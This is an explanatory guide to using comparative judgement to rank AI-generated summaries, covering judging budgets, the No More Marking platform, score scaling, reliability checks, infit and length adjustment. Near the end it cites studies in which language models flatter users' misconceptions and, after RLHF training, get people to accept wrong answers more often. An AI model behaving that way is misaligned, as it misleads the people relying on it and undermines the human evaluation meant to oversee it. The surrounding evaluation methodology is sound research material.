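Suppose a comparison takes 40 seconds, reading a report takes each judge ten minutes, and instructions and practice take another ten. If ten judges each make 40 comparisons, they produce 400 judgements, and each summary appears 20 times. The same 400 judgements can serve three aims.

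| | One scale for forty summaries | Five models on eight reports | Five models on forty reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Judgements | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Judges | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reports per judge | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Reading per judge | 80 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Comparing per judge | 27 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Total per judge, with instructions | 117 minutes | 77 minutes | 77 minutes |
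| Total for the panel | 19.4 hours | 12.8 hours | 12.8 hours |

In all three designs, judges spend more time reading the reports than comparing the summaries. A single scale takes the most time, because each judge has to read all eight reports. Halving the number of judgements to 200 would save only about 13 minutes per judge.

To compare models, an evaluator can have five judges assess each of eight reports or one judge assess each of forty. Both designs take the same amount of judges' time and compare each pair of models forty times, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points. With only eight reports, the forty results are less independent, so the real margin is probably wider. An evaluator who wants to choose a model should therefore use more reports, if they are available.

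Two spare judges would add a fifth to the total judging time and protect the exercise if someone drops out or judges carelessly. Longer texts increase the time much more. Lawyers needed 1.9 minutes to compare a pair of legal responses, so 400 comparisons at that pace would take 12.7 hours, not counting any background reading. At GDPval's pace, they would take more than 400 hours.

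## Running and scoring a task on No More Marking

No More Marking is a British company whose software schools use to judge pupils' writing. According to the teachers' magazine Tes, Chris Wheadon founded it after working at the exam board AQA as a senior psychometrician, a specialist in measuring abilities. By its own count, the company has worked with more than 2,000 schools in England and Wales since 2017 and assessed over 3 million pieces of writing. Anyone can open a free account on its website and run a task with human judges, so an evaluator could use it for the forty summaries. Paying subscribers can also have a language model do most of the judging.

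No More Marking claims in *Innovative Assessment*, a page for new users, that comparative judgement is as accurate as double or triple marking and takes about as long as single marking, or less. However, Walland and Benton's examiners needed about twice as long for ten comparisons per essay as for one round of detailed marking.

Those examiners took 3.7 minutes per comparison, whereas No More Marking reports 27 to 34 seconds for its teachers. At half a minute each, the examiners' comparisons would have taken just over six hours instead of 46. The claim about time therefore depends on very quick decisions, which are easier with a page written by an eight-year-old than with a dense summary. Timing a few judges on the real texts would give an evaluator a better basis for planning than the company's figure.

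### Preparing the texts

A *custom task* is one that the user designs, unlike the company's national tasks, which many schools do at the same time. Schools usually print coded answer sheets for a custom task, which pupils write on by hand. For texts collected for research, No More Marking's *What type of tasks can I create?* recommends ordinary PDFs instead. The evaluator saves each summary as its own PDF, creates a task with "Use Codes" set to "No", and uploads the files.

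According to No More Marking's *How do I create a custom task?*, the website builds its list of "candidates" (the items to judge) from the file names if the task doesn't use coded sheets. If a file name includes a model's name, that name will therefore appear in the list. It is safer to give each file a random code, such as T17, and keep a separate spreadsheet of the model and report each code stands for. The title in a PDF's properties can also reveal the model, so the evaluator should clear it.

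The coded sheets remove pupils' names automatically, but the evaluator has to find any clues to which model wrote a generated text. A chatbot may name itself or open with a stock phrase to the user. The evaluator can delete such lines from every summary, or leave them all in if readers would see them, but should decide which before reading any of the texts. Correcting spelling or facts would change the quality being measured.

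All the summaries should also have the same font, margins and line spacing. Models often mark headings and bold type with symbols such as hash signs and asterisks, which a chat window turns into formatting. If the evaluator pastes the raw text into a document, one model's summary may have formatted headings while another's has stray symbols. Any human-written summaries need the same layout too, because a different one would show judges that a person wrote them.

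Judges also need to know which report each summary belongs to. The evaluator can print the report's title at the top of each PDF and send the judges the reports in advance.

### Setting the question and inviting the judges

The form for a new task has a field for the question, which stays on the screen during judging, and another for background information, which judges see before they start. The company suggests short questions such as "the better essay?". For the summaries, the question field could hold the question about usefulness to a manager with no time to read the report. The background field could hold instructions to read the reports first and guidance on how to treat factual errors.

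No More Marking's *Setting up judges* recommends ten judgements per candidate as a general rule. Sixty texts would need 600 judgements, or 50 each for twelve judges, and each text would appear in about twenty comparisons. The forty summaries would need 400 judgements, the same as the budget worked out earlier for a single scale.

The evaluator enters the expected number of judges, and the website calculates each judge's quota. It then produces a sign-up link to send to the panel. Judges register with an email address and receive a personal link, which lets them stop and return later. If someone drops out, the evaluator can raise the other judges' quotas.

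Opening the link before sending it out is a good way to check that the PDFs are readable. The evaluator should exclude any trial judgements from the scoring.

An evaluator who only wants to compare models may want judges to compare only summaries of the same report. One way is to create eight tasks, one for each report, with five summaries in each. At ten judgements per summary, each task needs 50 judgements, so the total is still 400.

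The scores from the eight tasks would not be comparable, because each task has its own zero. But the evaluator can download the individual choices, replace the codes with model names, and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all 400 choices.

### What the judges do

A judge sees two texts with the question above them and clicks the left or right button to choose the better one. The website places the texts on the left and right at random. No More Marking's *A guide for AWA judges*, written for teachers in an Australian writing assessment, describes an Undo button that removes the last judgement if the judge clicked the wrong side. Judges can also leave a comment on a pair, for example to tell the evaluator that a PDF failed to display or that a summary named its author.

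No More Marking's *Judging Week*, written for schools, advises teachers to judge independently and save discussion for the end. The same advice applies to the summaries, because if two judges discuss each pair, their choices may be less independent than they look.

During judging, the evaluator can see how many judgements each person has made, how long they typically take and how often they choose the left-hand text. The scores update only when someone presses "Refresh Scores", so the evaluator needs to press it again before downloading the results.

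The two main files to download are a scores file, with a row for each text, and a judgements file, with a row for each judgement. According to No More Marking's *Feedback on judges*, the judgements file gives the judge's email address, the winning and losing texts, the time taken and the date. That list does not include which text was on the left, so an analyst could not use it to estimate a left-hand advantage as Arena did. The judgements file is worth keeping because, unlike the scores file, it contains enough information to refit the model.

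### The columns of the results file

The table below uses an invented summary to show how the main columns are related. The summary won 15 of its 20 comparisons, and for simplicity all its opponents had a quality estimate of 0.

| Column | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local Comparisons | Comparisons the text took part in within this task | 20 |
| Observed Score | Comparisons it won | 15 |
| Score | Wins that the fitted model expects | 15 |
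| Prop Score | Score divided by Local Comparisons | 0.75 |
| True Score | Quality estimate, in logits | 1.10 |
| True Score SE | Standard error of the quality estimate | 0.52 |
| Scaled Score | Quality estimate after conversion to the chosen range | 21.6 |
| Scaled Score SE | Standard error after the same conversion | 2.1 |

No More Marking's *Results* defines the Score column as the number of wins a text would have if the data fitted the model perfectly. The usual fitting method makes expected wins equal to actual wins, so Score and Observed Score should be almost identical, and comparing them is unlikely to reveal unusual texts.

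The website adjusts the results of texts that won or lost every comparison, because their estimates would otherwise be infinite. A summary with 20 wins out of 20 may therefore have a Score slightly below 20.

Prop Score is close to the text's win rate, and neither accounts for the strength of the opponents. If the invented summary had won 15 of 20 against opponents at −1 instead of 0, its Prop Score would still be 0.75, but its True Score would be 0.10 instead of 1.10. The evaluator should therefore rank the summaries by True Score or Scaled Score.

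The "True Score" column is poorly named because it contains estimates, whereas a true score in test theory is usually what someone would get if the measurement had no error. An estimate of 1.10 logits with a standard error of 0.52 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.1 logits.

The file also has columns for moderation comparisons and infit, and gives each text's position within the task as a percentile, a score with a mean of 100, and one of nine bands.

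### From True Scores to scaled scores

True Scores average zero, so many are negative, and they have no fixed maximum. Few teachers would want to give a pupil a score of −1.3, so the website converts True Scores to a range that the user chooses by setting the minimum and the distance from it to the maximum.

No More Marking's *How is a scaled score calculated?* works through an example in which True Scores run from −2.8 to 3.2 and the user wants scaled scores from 6 to 30. The True Scores cover 6 logits and the new range covers 24 points, so each logit becomes 4 points:

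(30 − 6) / (3.2 − (−2.8)) = 24 / 6 = 4

Multiplying the lowest True Score by 4 gives −11.2. It has to become 6, so the website adds 17.2 to every score:

6 − (−2.8 × 4) = 17.2

The full conversion is:

scaled score = 4 × True Score + 17.2

The lowest text gets 4 × (−2.8) + 17.2 = 6 and the highest gets 4 × 3.2 + 17.2 = 30. A text of average quality gets 17.2, slightly below the midpoint of 18, because the best text is further from the average than the worst is. Multiplying by 4 also scales the standard errors, but adding 17.2 does not affect them. The invented summary, with a True Score of 1.10 and a standard error of 0.52, therefore scores 21.6 with a standard error of 2.1.

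This conversion preserves the order of the texts and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but a point can equal a different number of logits in another task. Here, a text 12 points ahead of another is 3 logits ahead and should win 95% of their comparisons. If a second task used the same range of 6 to 30 but its True Scores ran only from −1 to 1, each logit would become 12 points. A 12-point lead would then equal 1 logit, and the higher-scoring text should win only 73% of the comparisons.

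In a task without anchor texts, this conversion also stretches the scores so that at least one text gets the maximum and at least one gets the minimum, whether or not the texts differ much. This produces the full range of scores that the company advertises in contrast to rubric marks, which tend to bunch in the middle.

If judges tossed a coin for each of the 400 choices between the forty summaries, one summary would still score 30 and another 6. The problem would show in the Scaled Score SE, which would be between 5 and 6 points, compared with about 2 in the company's example if each text had twenty comparisons.

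The conversion depends on the estimates for the best and worst texts, which are also the least certain. If one more win, or a different adjustment for an unbeaten text, raised the top True Score from 3.2 to 4.4, each logit would become 3.3 points instead of 4. The average text's scaled score would fall from 17.2 to about 15, although nothing about that text had changed. An evaluator who publishes scaled scores should therefore also publish the True Scores, or at least the number of points per logit.

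### How many schools share one scale

If each school judged only its own pupils, the best essay in a weak school would get the same score as the best essay in a strong one. No More Marking solves this with *moderation*, in which teachers also judge a sample of essays from other schools.

According to No More Marking's *Local judgements and moderation judgements*, every fifth judgement in the national primary assessment is a moderation judgement, as is every tenth judgement in the secondary assessment. A primary teacher with a quota of 50 therefore makes 40 judgements between pupils at the same school and 10 between pupils at other schools. Teachers in small schools do more moderation, and if ten or fewer pupils take part, every judgement is a moderation judgement.

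Teachers never compare one of their own pupils with a pupil from elsewhere, so they cannot favour their own school. They could still favour one of their pupils over another, but this would not raise the school's scores overall, because teachers at other schools judge its moderation sample.

Wheadon, Barmby and colleagues used a design of this kind with 55,599 pupils in 2017–18. They concluded that it showed promise as a fair way to assess writing on a large scale (*A comparative judgement approach to the large-scale assessment of primary writing*, 2020). The researchers included the founder of No More Marking.

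The essays in the moderation sample connect the scales, because each has a position both within its own school and among the essays from all schools. No More Marking described the process in 2026 for a set of mock exams. Each school's marks for a 40-mark question first ran from 0 to 40. The company then had 20% of the scripts from every school judged against each other and adjusted the marks to fit. After the adjustment, one school's marks might run from 4 to 39 and a weaker school's from 0 to 36. If the adjustment is a simple stretch and shift, a mark of 20 would become 21.5 at the first school and 18 at the weaker one.

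Linking a school to the common scale adds a separate error. Suppose a school has 60 pupils and submits 12 of their essays to the moderation sample, where each essay appears in about 20 comparisons. A rough calculation gives a standard error of 0.2 logits for the school's position. This error is small for any one pupil, but it shifts every score in the school in the same direction, so averaging the scores does not reduce it.

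A similar method can link tasks held at different times. The company gives subscribers sets of anchor texts from its national assessments, with scores on a scale from about 300 to 700. Users can also make their own anchors by adding selected texts from a finished task to a new one, as No More Marking's *Creating anchors from custom tasks* describes. The anchors have to be in the new task before judging begins, because the link comes from comparisons between old and new texts.

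If a new model appears after the evaluator has scored the forty summaries, the evaluator could choose eight of them, spread from the bottom of the scale to the top, and have judges compare them with the new model's summaries of the same reports. This would show whether the new model had improved on the others, without all forty summaries having to be judged again.

### Eight ChatGPT essays in a school assessment

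In 2023, No More Marking used a national assessment to compare ChatGPT's writing with children's. About 50,000 Year 4 pupils, aged eight or nine, had written about whether to ban mobile phones for under-13s. The company added a made-up school with eight essays by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote some from the pupils' prompt and others from altered prompts, including a few meant to be funny.

Nobody edited the essays, but friends of the staff and their children copied them out by hand, because a printed page would have been obvious among thousands of handwritten ones. Typing all the summaries in one format served the same purpose.

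*Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?* reports an assessment in which No More Marking told teachers that eight of the essays were by ChatGPT and offered a prize for identifying one. Of the 12,595 teachers who took part, 112 each judged a ChatGPT essay once. Only two of them flagged one, and both flagged the same essay, which came from one of the humorous prompts. Teachers flagged 105 other judgements by mistake, and two children's essays received four flags each, more than any ChatGPT essay.

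Teachers in the experiment rarely noticed a ChatGPT essay while deciding which essay was better. The company concluded that teachers cannot spot one, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. Flagging was optional, and very few of the teachers would ever see a ChatGPT essay. A teacher asked to classify every essay as human or generated might have done better. The company also pointed out that these teachers didn't know the pupils, and that a teacher might well notice a sudden change in the writing of a child in their own class.

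The low detection rate also suggests that most judges compared the texts without knowing which was generated, so a bias for or against AI is unlikely to explain the scores.

No More Marking compared the eight essays' scores with those of the 14,083 scripts in the moderation sample. All four essays written to the pupils' unaltered prompt came in the top 7%. The best two were in the top 1% and within the margin of error of the highest-scoring script. The three essays outside the top 7% were all written to prompts that the company had made unusual or had changed to include errors.

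Placing generated texts on a scale of human writing shows how they compare with people's work, which comparisons between models cannot show. Because the essays shared a scale with 14,083 scripts, the company could say that, in the opinion of primary teachers, a typical generated essay was better than the work of more than nine in ten pupils.

The high scores do not show why the teachers preferred these essays, because the teachers recorded only which essay they chose, not whether they chose it for its faultless spelling or its ideas. The company argued, perhaps rightly, that accuracy alone would not have been enough and that the essays must also have had some style and originality.

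The pupils' age also limited what the experiment could measure. The company wrote that ChatGPT had essentially reached the task's score ceiling. The True Score scale has no upper limit, so the ceiling came from a lack of strong scripts to compare with ChatGPT's.

Each ChatGPT essay was in 14 comparisons on average. Winning all 14 would do little to show whether an essay was somewhat better or far better than the best pupils' essays.

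Stronger opponents would fix this, and the company planned to repeat the test with essays by older pupils. To compare the forty summaries with human work, an evaluator should likewise include human summaries of widely varying quality, some by writers likely to beat the models. ChatGPT's position in 2023 also doesn't show where current models would rank, and they would probably need adult opponents from the start.

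### RM Compare and Comproved

Other platforms produce the same kind of result. RM Compare, from the British assessment company RM, also shows judges two items and a question and asks them to choose A or B. It differs mainly in how it picks the pairs.

RM Compare uses adaptive pairing. It starts with random pairs, ranks the items after each round, and then avoids pairing items from opposite ends of the ranking. In an example from RM Compare's *Adaptivity*, 36 judges assessed 131 items, and the software reported a reliability of 0.86 after twelve rounds. Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability, so this figure may not be directly comparable with one from random pairs. RM Compare also lets users turn a finished ranking into a "ruler" for measuring new work, which is useful for the same reasons as No More Marking's anchors.

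Researchers at the University of Antwerp, Ghent University and the research institute imec designed Comproved, which pairs texts at random. In *Comproved*, Goossens, Groen and Lambrechts (2021) give an example in which five assessors judge 30 pairs each from a set of twenty texts, so that each text appears 15 times. At three minutes per comparison, each assessor would need 90 minutes. Goossens co-founded the platform, but the three acknowledge in their guide that the method is poorly suited to papers of dozens of pages, because reading each one several times takes too long.

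Comproved can also ask judges to describe the strengths and weaknesses of each text, and universities often use it for students' feedback on each other's work. Goossens and colleagues describe one case in which a hundred students compared their classmates' papers. A lecturer had already failed fourteen of the papers, and all fourteen were among the twenty that the students ranked lowest. The lecturer later relied on the students' comparisons for most of the marking, but still read the bottom 40% of the papers to set the pass mark.

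## Checking whether the result can be trusted

Comparative judgement software gives every text a score even if the judges chose at random. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that other judges would produce much the same scores, and that the judges rewarded quality rather than something that tends to accompany it.

### Scale separation reliability

The usual first check is scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variance in quality estimates that is not estimation error. Kinnear and colleagues give the formula:

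reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the quality estimates, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. An evaluator using No More Marking can calculate both from the True Score and True Score SE columns. Suppose the standard deviation is 2.0 logits and the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of MSE, is 0.8:

(4 − 0.64) / 4 = 0.84

About 84% of the variance then comes from differences between the texts, and 16% is error.

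The formula shows why reliability is lower for similar texts. If the error stays at 0.8 but the standard deviation is only 1.0, reliability falls to 0.36, although each text's position is known just as precisely. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, a paper on essays by language learners, cites one study with a reliability of about 0.90 after 11 comparisons per text and another with only 0.72 after about 20. A narrower range of quality is one possible reason for such a difference.

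An evaluator could even raise the reliability by adding bad texts. Suppose the estimates for the forty summaries have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.5, which gives a reliability of 0.75. Adding four very poor summaries at −4 logits, each with a standard error of 1.0, would raise it to about 0.86 without making the order of the original forty any more certain.

Reliability is also different from agreement between judges. In the example with a reliability of 0.84, two judges shown the same random pair would pick the same text only about 74% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise the reliability to 0.91 by making each text's position more precise, but two judges would still agree on only about 74% of pairs.

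The reliability figure is an estimate. Kinnear and colleagues cite simulations by Crompvoets and colleagues, who recommended at least 41 appearances per text for an accurate estimate, or fewer when the texts are numerous or vary widely. With 20 appearances each, the forty summaries might have a reliability of 0.78 in one exercise and 0.82 in the next, so an evaluator shouldn't treat 0.8 as a strict cutoff between good and bad results.

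### Splitting the judges into two groups

No More Marking's *Reliability* calls scale separation reliability "contentious and arguably opaque" and recommends reporting a split-half check beside it. The check works as follows:

1. Divide the judges at random into two groups.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to each group's choices separately, so that every text has two scores.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.
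4. Repeat with new random groups, typically 100 times or more, and report the median or mean correlation.

The result measures how well the scores from one panel match those from another, each half the size of the original. Ten judges can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so an evaluator could try them all.

Each half has only half of the data, so the correlation usually understates the reliability of the full exercise. Researchers sometimes correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a correlation of ρ into 2ρ/(1 + ρ), so 0.72 becomes 0.84. The formula was developed for tests made up of separate questions, so it is approximate here.

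The two checks often agree. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, split the judges in each of 26 assessments into halves and found that the average correlation between halves was close to the scale separation reliability for the full panel. They warn that the halves are not fully independent, because the pairing software uses all the judges' earlier comparisons to choose the next pair. Recruiting a second panel avoids this problem but doubles the cost.

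Neither check can reveal a preference that all the judges share. If everyone on the panel favours longer summaries, both halves will too, and their scores will correlate well.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive pairing, which matches texts that have done about equally well so far, can make random choices look like a reliable scale. Suppose judges toss a coin for every choice among sixteen equally good texts. The software begins by pairing texts that have the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After four rounds, one text has won all four comparisons and another has lost all four, by luck.

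Under random pairing, the lucky text would later lose about half of its comparisons with ordinary opponents, and its estimate would move back towards the middle. Under adaptive pairing, it mostly meets other lucky texts and beats them half the time, so the model places it level with them, near the top. Unlucky texts stay near the bottom for the same reason. The estimates remain spread out, and the formula counts that spread as real differences between texts.

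*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that random data can produce a reliability above 0.8. This cast doubt on some high published figures, such as the 0.97 that Whitehouse and Pollitt reported for geography essays.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, measured how much adaptive pairing inflates reliability, using real English essays. An adaptive exercise produced a reliability of 0.97. They then had judges compare every possible pair in a subset of the essays, which showed how much adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. The corrected reliability was 0.82, so error made up about 18% of the variance instead of 3%. A separate exercise without adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scores correlated slightly better than the adaptive scores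 with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for a different essay.

A high reliability figure can also overstate the agreement between panels. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a study in which two teams ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability was 0.95, but the correlation between the teams' results was only 0.64. The gap was smaller in two studies of mathematics that used the same pairing software, where reliability was about 0.9 and the correlations between panels were 0.86 and 0.87.

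Kimbell, who worked on the project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that developed the adaptive method, accepts that the original software inflated reliability. He argues for reducing adaptivity rather than removing it. The original software paired texts about 0.67 logits apart. In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated the judging of 100 items and found that reliability was inflated most in the first ten rounds and when judges discriminated poorly between items. With expert judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

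One recommendation for adaptive comparative judgement was to set a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 logits between paired texts, and to trust the reliability figure only after 15 rounds with a 1.5-logit minimum or 12 rounds with a 2.5-logit minimum. Bramley told Kimbell that a 1.5-logit gap and at least 15 rounds seemed sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile. RM Compare has since adopted the recommendations.

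Bramley's question is a good one because the wider gap removes much of the adaptive method's advantage. A comparison between texts 1.5 logits apart adds 0.15 to the sum that determines the standard error, while a comparison between evenly matched texts adds 0.25. Random pairs add about 0.12 on average if the texts have a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, which Bramley considers realistic, so the safer adaptive method adds at most about a fifth more than random pairing. If the standard deviation is only 1 logit, as it might be for forty competent summaries, random pairs add 0.18 and are the better choice.

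### Judges and texts that do not fit

Reliability describes the whole exercise, while infit helps to find the individual judges or texts behind a problem. It compares how surprising the choices were with how surprising the model expects them to be:

infit = Σ(*x* − *p*)² / Σ*p*(1 − *p*)

For each comparison, *p* is the model's probability that the first text wins, and *x* is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. A judge's infit covers all the comparisons the judge made, and a text's infit covers all those it appeared in. Both have an expected value of about 1.

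Suppose a judge makes 40 comparisons, and in each one the better text has an 80% chance of winning. The model predicts eight upsets, which would give an infit of exactly 1. Four upsets would give 0.63, and eleven would give 1.28. A judge who chose by tossing a coin would produce about twenty, for an infit of 2.1.

No More Marking advises that values above 1.2 suggest more inconsistency than normal. In this example, a judge who behaves exactly as the model predicts still has about a one-in-six chance of eleven or more upsets. A panel of ten such judges would therefore probably include one or two above 1.2 by luck alone, so a value above 1.2 justifies a closer look at a judge but not their removal.

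Infit is also less useful when the pairs are close. If both texts have a 50% chance of winning, either choice is equally surprising, so the judge's infit is 1 whichever text they choose. A judge who sees mostly close pairs, as under strongly adaptive pairing, could choose at random and still have an infit near 1.

If a text has a high infit, judges have preferred it to some stronger texts and rejected it in favour of some weaker ones. It may be a summary with an unusual insight and an obvious error, or a PDF that some judges could not read properly. A very low infit usually just means that the judges were unanimous. No More Marking gives the example of a pupil whose work won all 23 of its comparisons.

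### Careless judges and judges with different values

A judge may have a high infit because they were careless or because they consistently hold a view that most of the panel does not share. The evaluator can start by checking the judge's typical time per judgement and share of left-hand choices, but the most informative test is to show the judge about ten of the surprising pairs again, with the sides swapped. Someone choosing at random would repeat nine or more of the ten choices only about 1% of the time. A judge who repeats that many probably means them, and the evaluator can ask why.

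Speed is harder to interpret. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) had nine examiners compare 107 law exam papers on RM Compare. In the climate law course, two of the five examiners averaged only 18 to 24 seconds per comparison, although the answers ran from 1,000 to 3,000 words. Examiners saw most papers more than once, so some quick choices may have relied on an earlier reading, but some examiners admitted reading only parts of the papers. Reliability for climate law was still 0.89, higher than the 0.85 for tax law, where examiners worked much more slowly. The two courses differed in other ways too, but the result shows that reliability can be high even when some examiners read hurriedly.

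The evaluator can remove a careless judge's choices, collect replacements and refit the model, but should keep the choices of a judge who understood the question and simply disagreed with the others. Removing dissenters makes the remaining judges look more consistent, so higher reliability afterwards is not evidence that the removal was right. The evaluator should set the rule for removal before seeing the scores, and report whether the removal changed the order of the texts.

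### Two opposed groups on one scale

Individual checks can miss a panel that splits into groups. Suppose half of the judges care mostly about accuracy and half mostly about coverage, and they compare three summaries. Summary A is accurate but leaves a lot out, B covers a lot but contains errors, and C is reasonable on both. The table shows where each group would place the summaries and the result of fitting one model to everyone's choices.

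| Summary | Accuracy group | Coverage group | All judges together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate but thin | 2 | −2 | −0.15 |
| B: full but with errors | −2 | 2 | −0.15 |
| C: reasonable on both | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The combined scale puts C first, although neither group likes it best. It also rates A and B as equally good, although one group chooses A over B 98% of the time and the other chooses B over A just as often. If every judge sees the three pairs equally often, each judge has an expected infit of about 1, because surprising choices in one pair offset unusually predictable choices in another.

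Random split halves may not reveal that a panel is divided between two sets of values, since each half will usually contain judges of both kinds. In a small panel, some splits will be lopsided by chance, so correlations that vary widely between splits are a warning of such a division. A better check is to split the judges by something that might affect their values, such as profession, and fit a separate scale for each group. The evaluator can also have every judge compare the same few pairs and look for judges who repeatedly side together.

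Differences between judges are not always a problem. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* cites a study that found four types of judge. All of them cared mainly about argument and organisation, but some also paid particular attention to language and others to the use of sources. Combining such judges gives a broader view of quality. Differences are a problem when judges want opposite things, because there is then no collective view to distil. According to *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022), advocates base much of their case for the method's validity on the claim that it distils the collective view of expert judges.

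The combined scale can still be useful if one summary must serve a mixed audience, for which C may be the best compromise. If accountants and marketing staff could receive different summaries, the evaluator should report two scales.

### Cycles

A *cycle* occurs when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scale can represent this, because A would have to score higher than itself. If each of the three wins 60% of its comparisons with the next, the Bradley–Terry model gives them all the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

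Many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, arise by chance. If three texts are equally good and judges compare each pair once, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. A cycle is still unremarkable if each text wins by six comparisons to four. If each wins by 60 to 40, chance would produce a cycle that strong less than once in a thousand exercises.

A lasting cycle can arise even when no judge is inconsistent. Suppose one judge ranks the texts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. A single judge can also produce a cycle by using a different standard for each pair, preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for coverage and C to A for brevity.

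To tell these apart, the evaluator needs to see whether the cycle appears within individual judges' choices or only in the panel's totals. The budget of 400 judgements for forty summaries is too small to show this, because few pairs would appear more than once or twice. The evaluator could also have all ten judges compare every pair among five summaries, which would take another 100 judgements. If individual judges still produce cycles when they repeat the comparisons, the question probably needs to be more specific about what the summary is for.

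### Reporting disagreement pair by pair

The Bradley–Terry model gives each text one position, so its scores do not show which pairs divided the judges. *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement* (Gray, Lindsay and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps this information.

*Bayesian comparative judgement* treats each pair of texts, A and B, like a coin with an unknown bias. Before any judging, every win rate for A against B, from 0% to 100%, is equally plausible. Each choice makes some win rates more plausible and others less so. After *w* wins for A in *n* comparisons, A's win rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *w* and 1 + *n* − *w*.

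The software uses this distribution to calculate the probability that A's underlying win rate is above 50%, meaning that judges favour A overall. It also calculates an *expected agreement percentage*, which is the average distance of the plausible win rates from 50%, rescaled so that 0% means an even split and 100% means complete agreement.

| Choices for A and B | Probability that judges favour A | Expected agreement |
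|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 69% | 38% |
| 3 to 0 | 94% | 63% |
| 10 to 10 | 50% | 17% |

The software can flag contentious pairs for a senior assessor to decide. It also uses the judgements on all the pairs to estimate a range of likely ranks for each text. A report might show that a summary is most likely third but could easily be anywhere from second to fifth.

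Gray and colleagues tried the method with three experienced markers and short critical reviews by master's students. The markers made 145 comparisons among ten reviews, and the combined Bayesian ranking put 98% of pairs in the same order as the university's original marks. A Bradley–Terry ranking based on the same choices matched 96%, a difference of about one pair out of 45. When the markers gave ordinary marks to a different set of ten reviews, each of them matched the original order on only 60% to 64% of pairs. The trial is too small to show that the Bayesian ranking is more accurate than the Bradley–Terry ranking, so the better reason to use it is the detail it gives about disagreement.

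That detail requires several judgements per pair, which the trial had. Because the method estimates each pair separately, A's win over B and B's win over C don't inform the estimate for A against C. With 400 judgements of the forty summaries, most pairs would have one choice or none, and their expected agreement would still be 50%. The method therefore suits a shortlist better than a large collection. On a shortlist, it can also reveal a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the three pairs keep their own probabilities even though the final ranking must put the texts in order.

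### Whether judges reward quality

Judges can agree with each other and still reward the wrong things. Egelandsdal and Færstad compared the rankings of the law papers with the grades that examiners had given earlier in the ordinary way. An experienced examiner then looked for patterns in the papers whose grades differed by one step between the two methods. Of the 26 papers that did better in the comparisons, the examiner judged 13 fluent and readable and 4 lacking in fluency. Of the 25 that did worse, the examiner judged none fluent and 17 lacking in fluency.

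One tax law paper rose from a C to an A. Two reviewers independently gave it a D and a weak C, praising its very clear structure but finding its legal reasoning superficial. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the original grades came from single examiners and the search for patterns started from papers already sorted by outcome. But it fits the examiners' reports that presentation had influenced them more than they intended.

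Generated text makes this problem worse, because language models write fluently even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that endorsed a user's misconception over a correct one. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive model answers were and found that a confident tone distorted how many factual errors people noticed.

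Training a model on human judgements can make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check whether model answers were correct. Training on human feedback did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. These people assessed one answer at a time. Seeing two answers side by side might help, since a contradiction shows that at least one is wrong, but only if the judge then checks which.

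A pilot with planted errors can test whether judges' choices reflect accuracy. Judges who check the summaries against the reports should nearly always prefer an accurate summary to a copy with one important fact changed. If the judges choose the accurate version only slightly more than half the time, the scores mostly reflect something other than accuracy, and each summary needs a separate fact-check.

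### Adjusting for length and formatting

Length is the easiest of these influences to measure, and in JudgmentBench it accounted for a large share of the lawyers' preference for the better responses. Arena's style control estimates such effects by adding them to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the equation is:

ln(odds that A beats B) = *S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub> + β*z*

Here *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> are the quality estimates of the two chatbots, and *z* is the difference between their answers' lengths divided by the total length, measured in standard deviations. The statistical model estimates β, the advantage of being longer, together with *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub>. It can separate length from quality because each chatbot's answers vary in length, so when the same two chatbots are compared repeatedly, sometimes one gives the longer answer and sometimes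 the other does.

In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) applied this adjustment to Arena's votes, adding terms for headings, lists and bold type. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and the three for formatting were each about 0.03 or less. Between otherwise equal models, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would therefore win about 56% of votes. If a model wins 60% of its votes against another while writing answers longer by that amount, the adjustment reduces its lead from 0.41 logits to 0.16, equivalent to a win rate of 54%.

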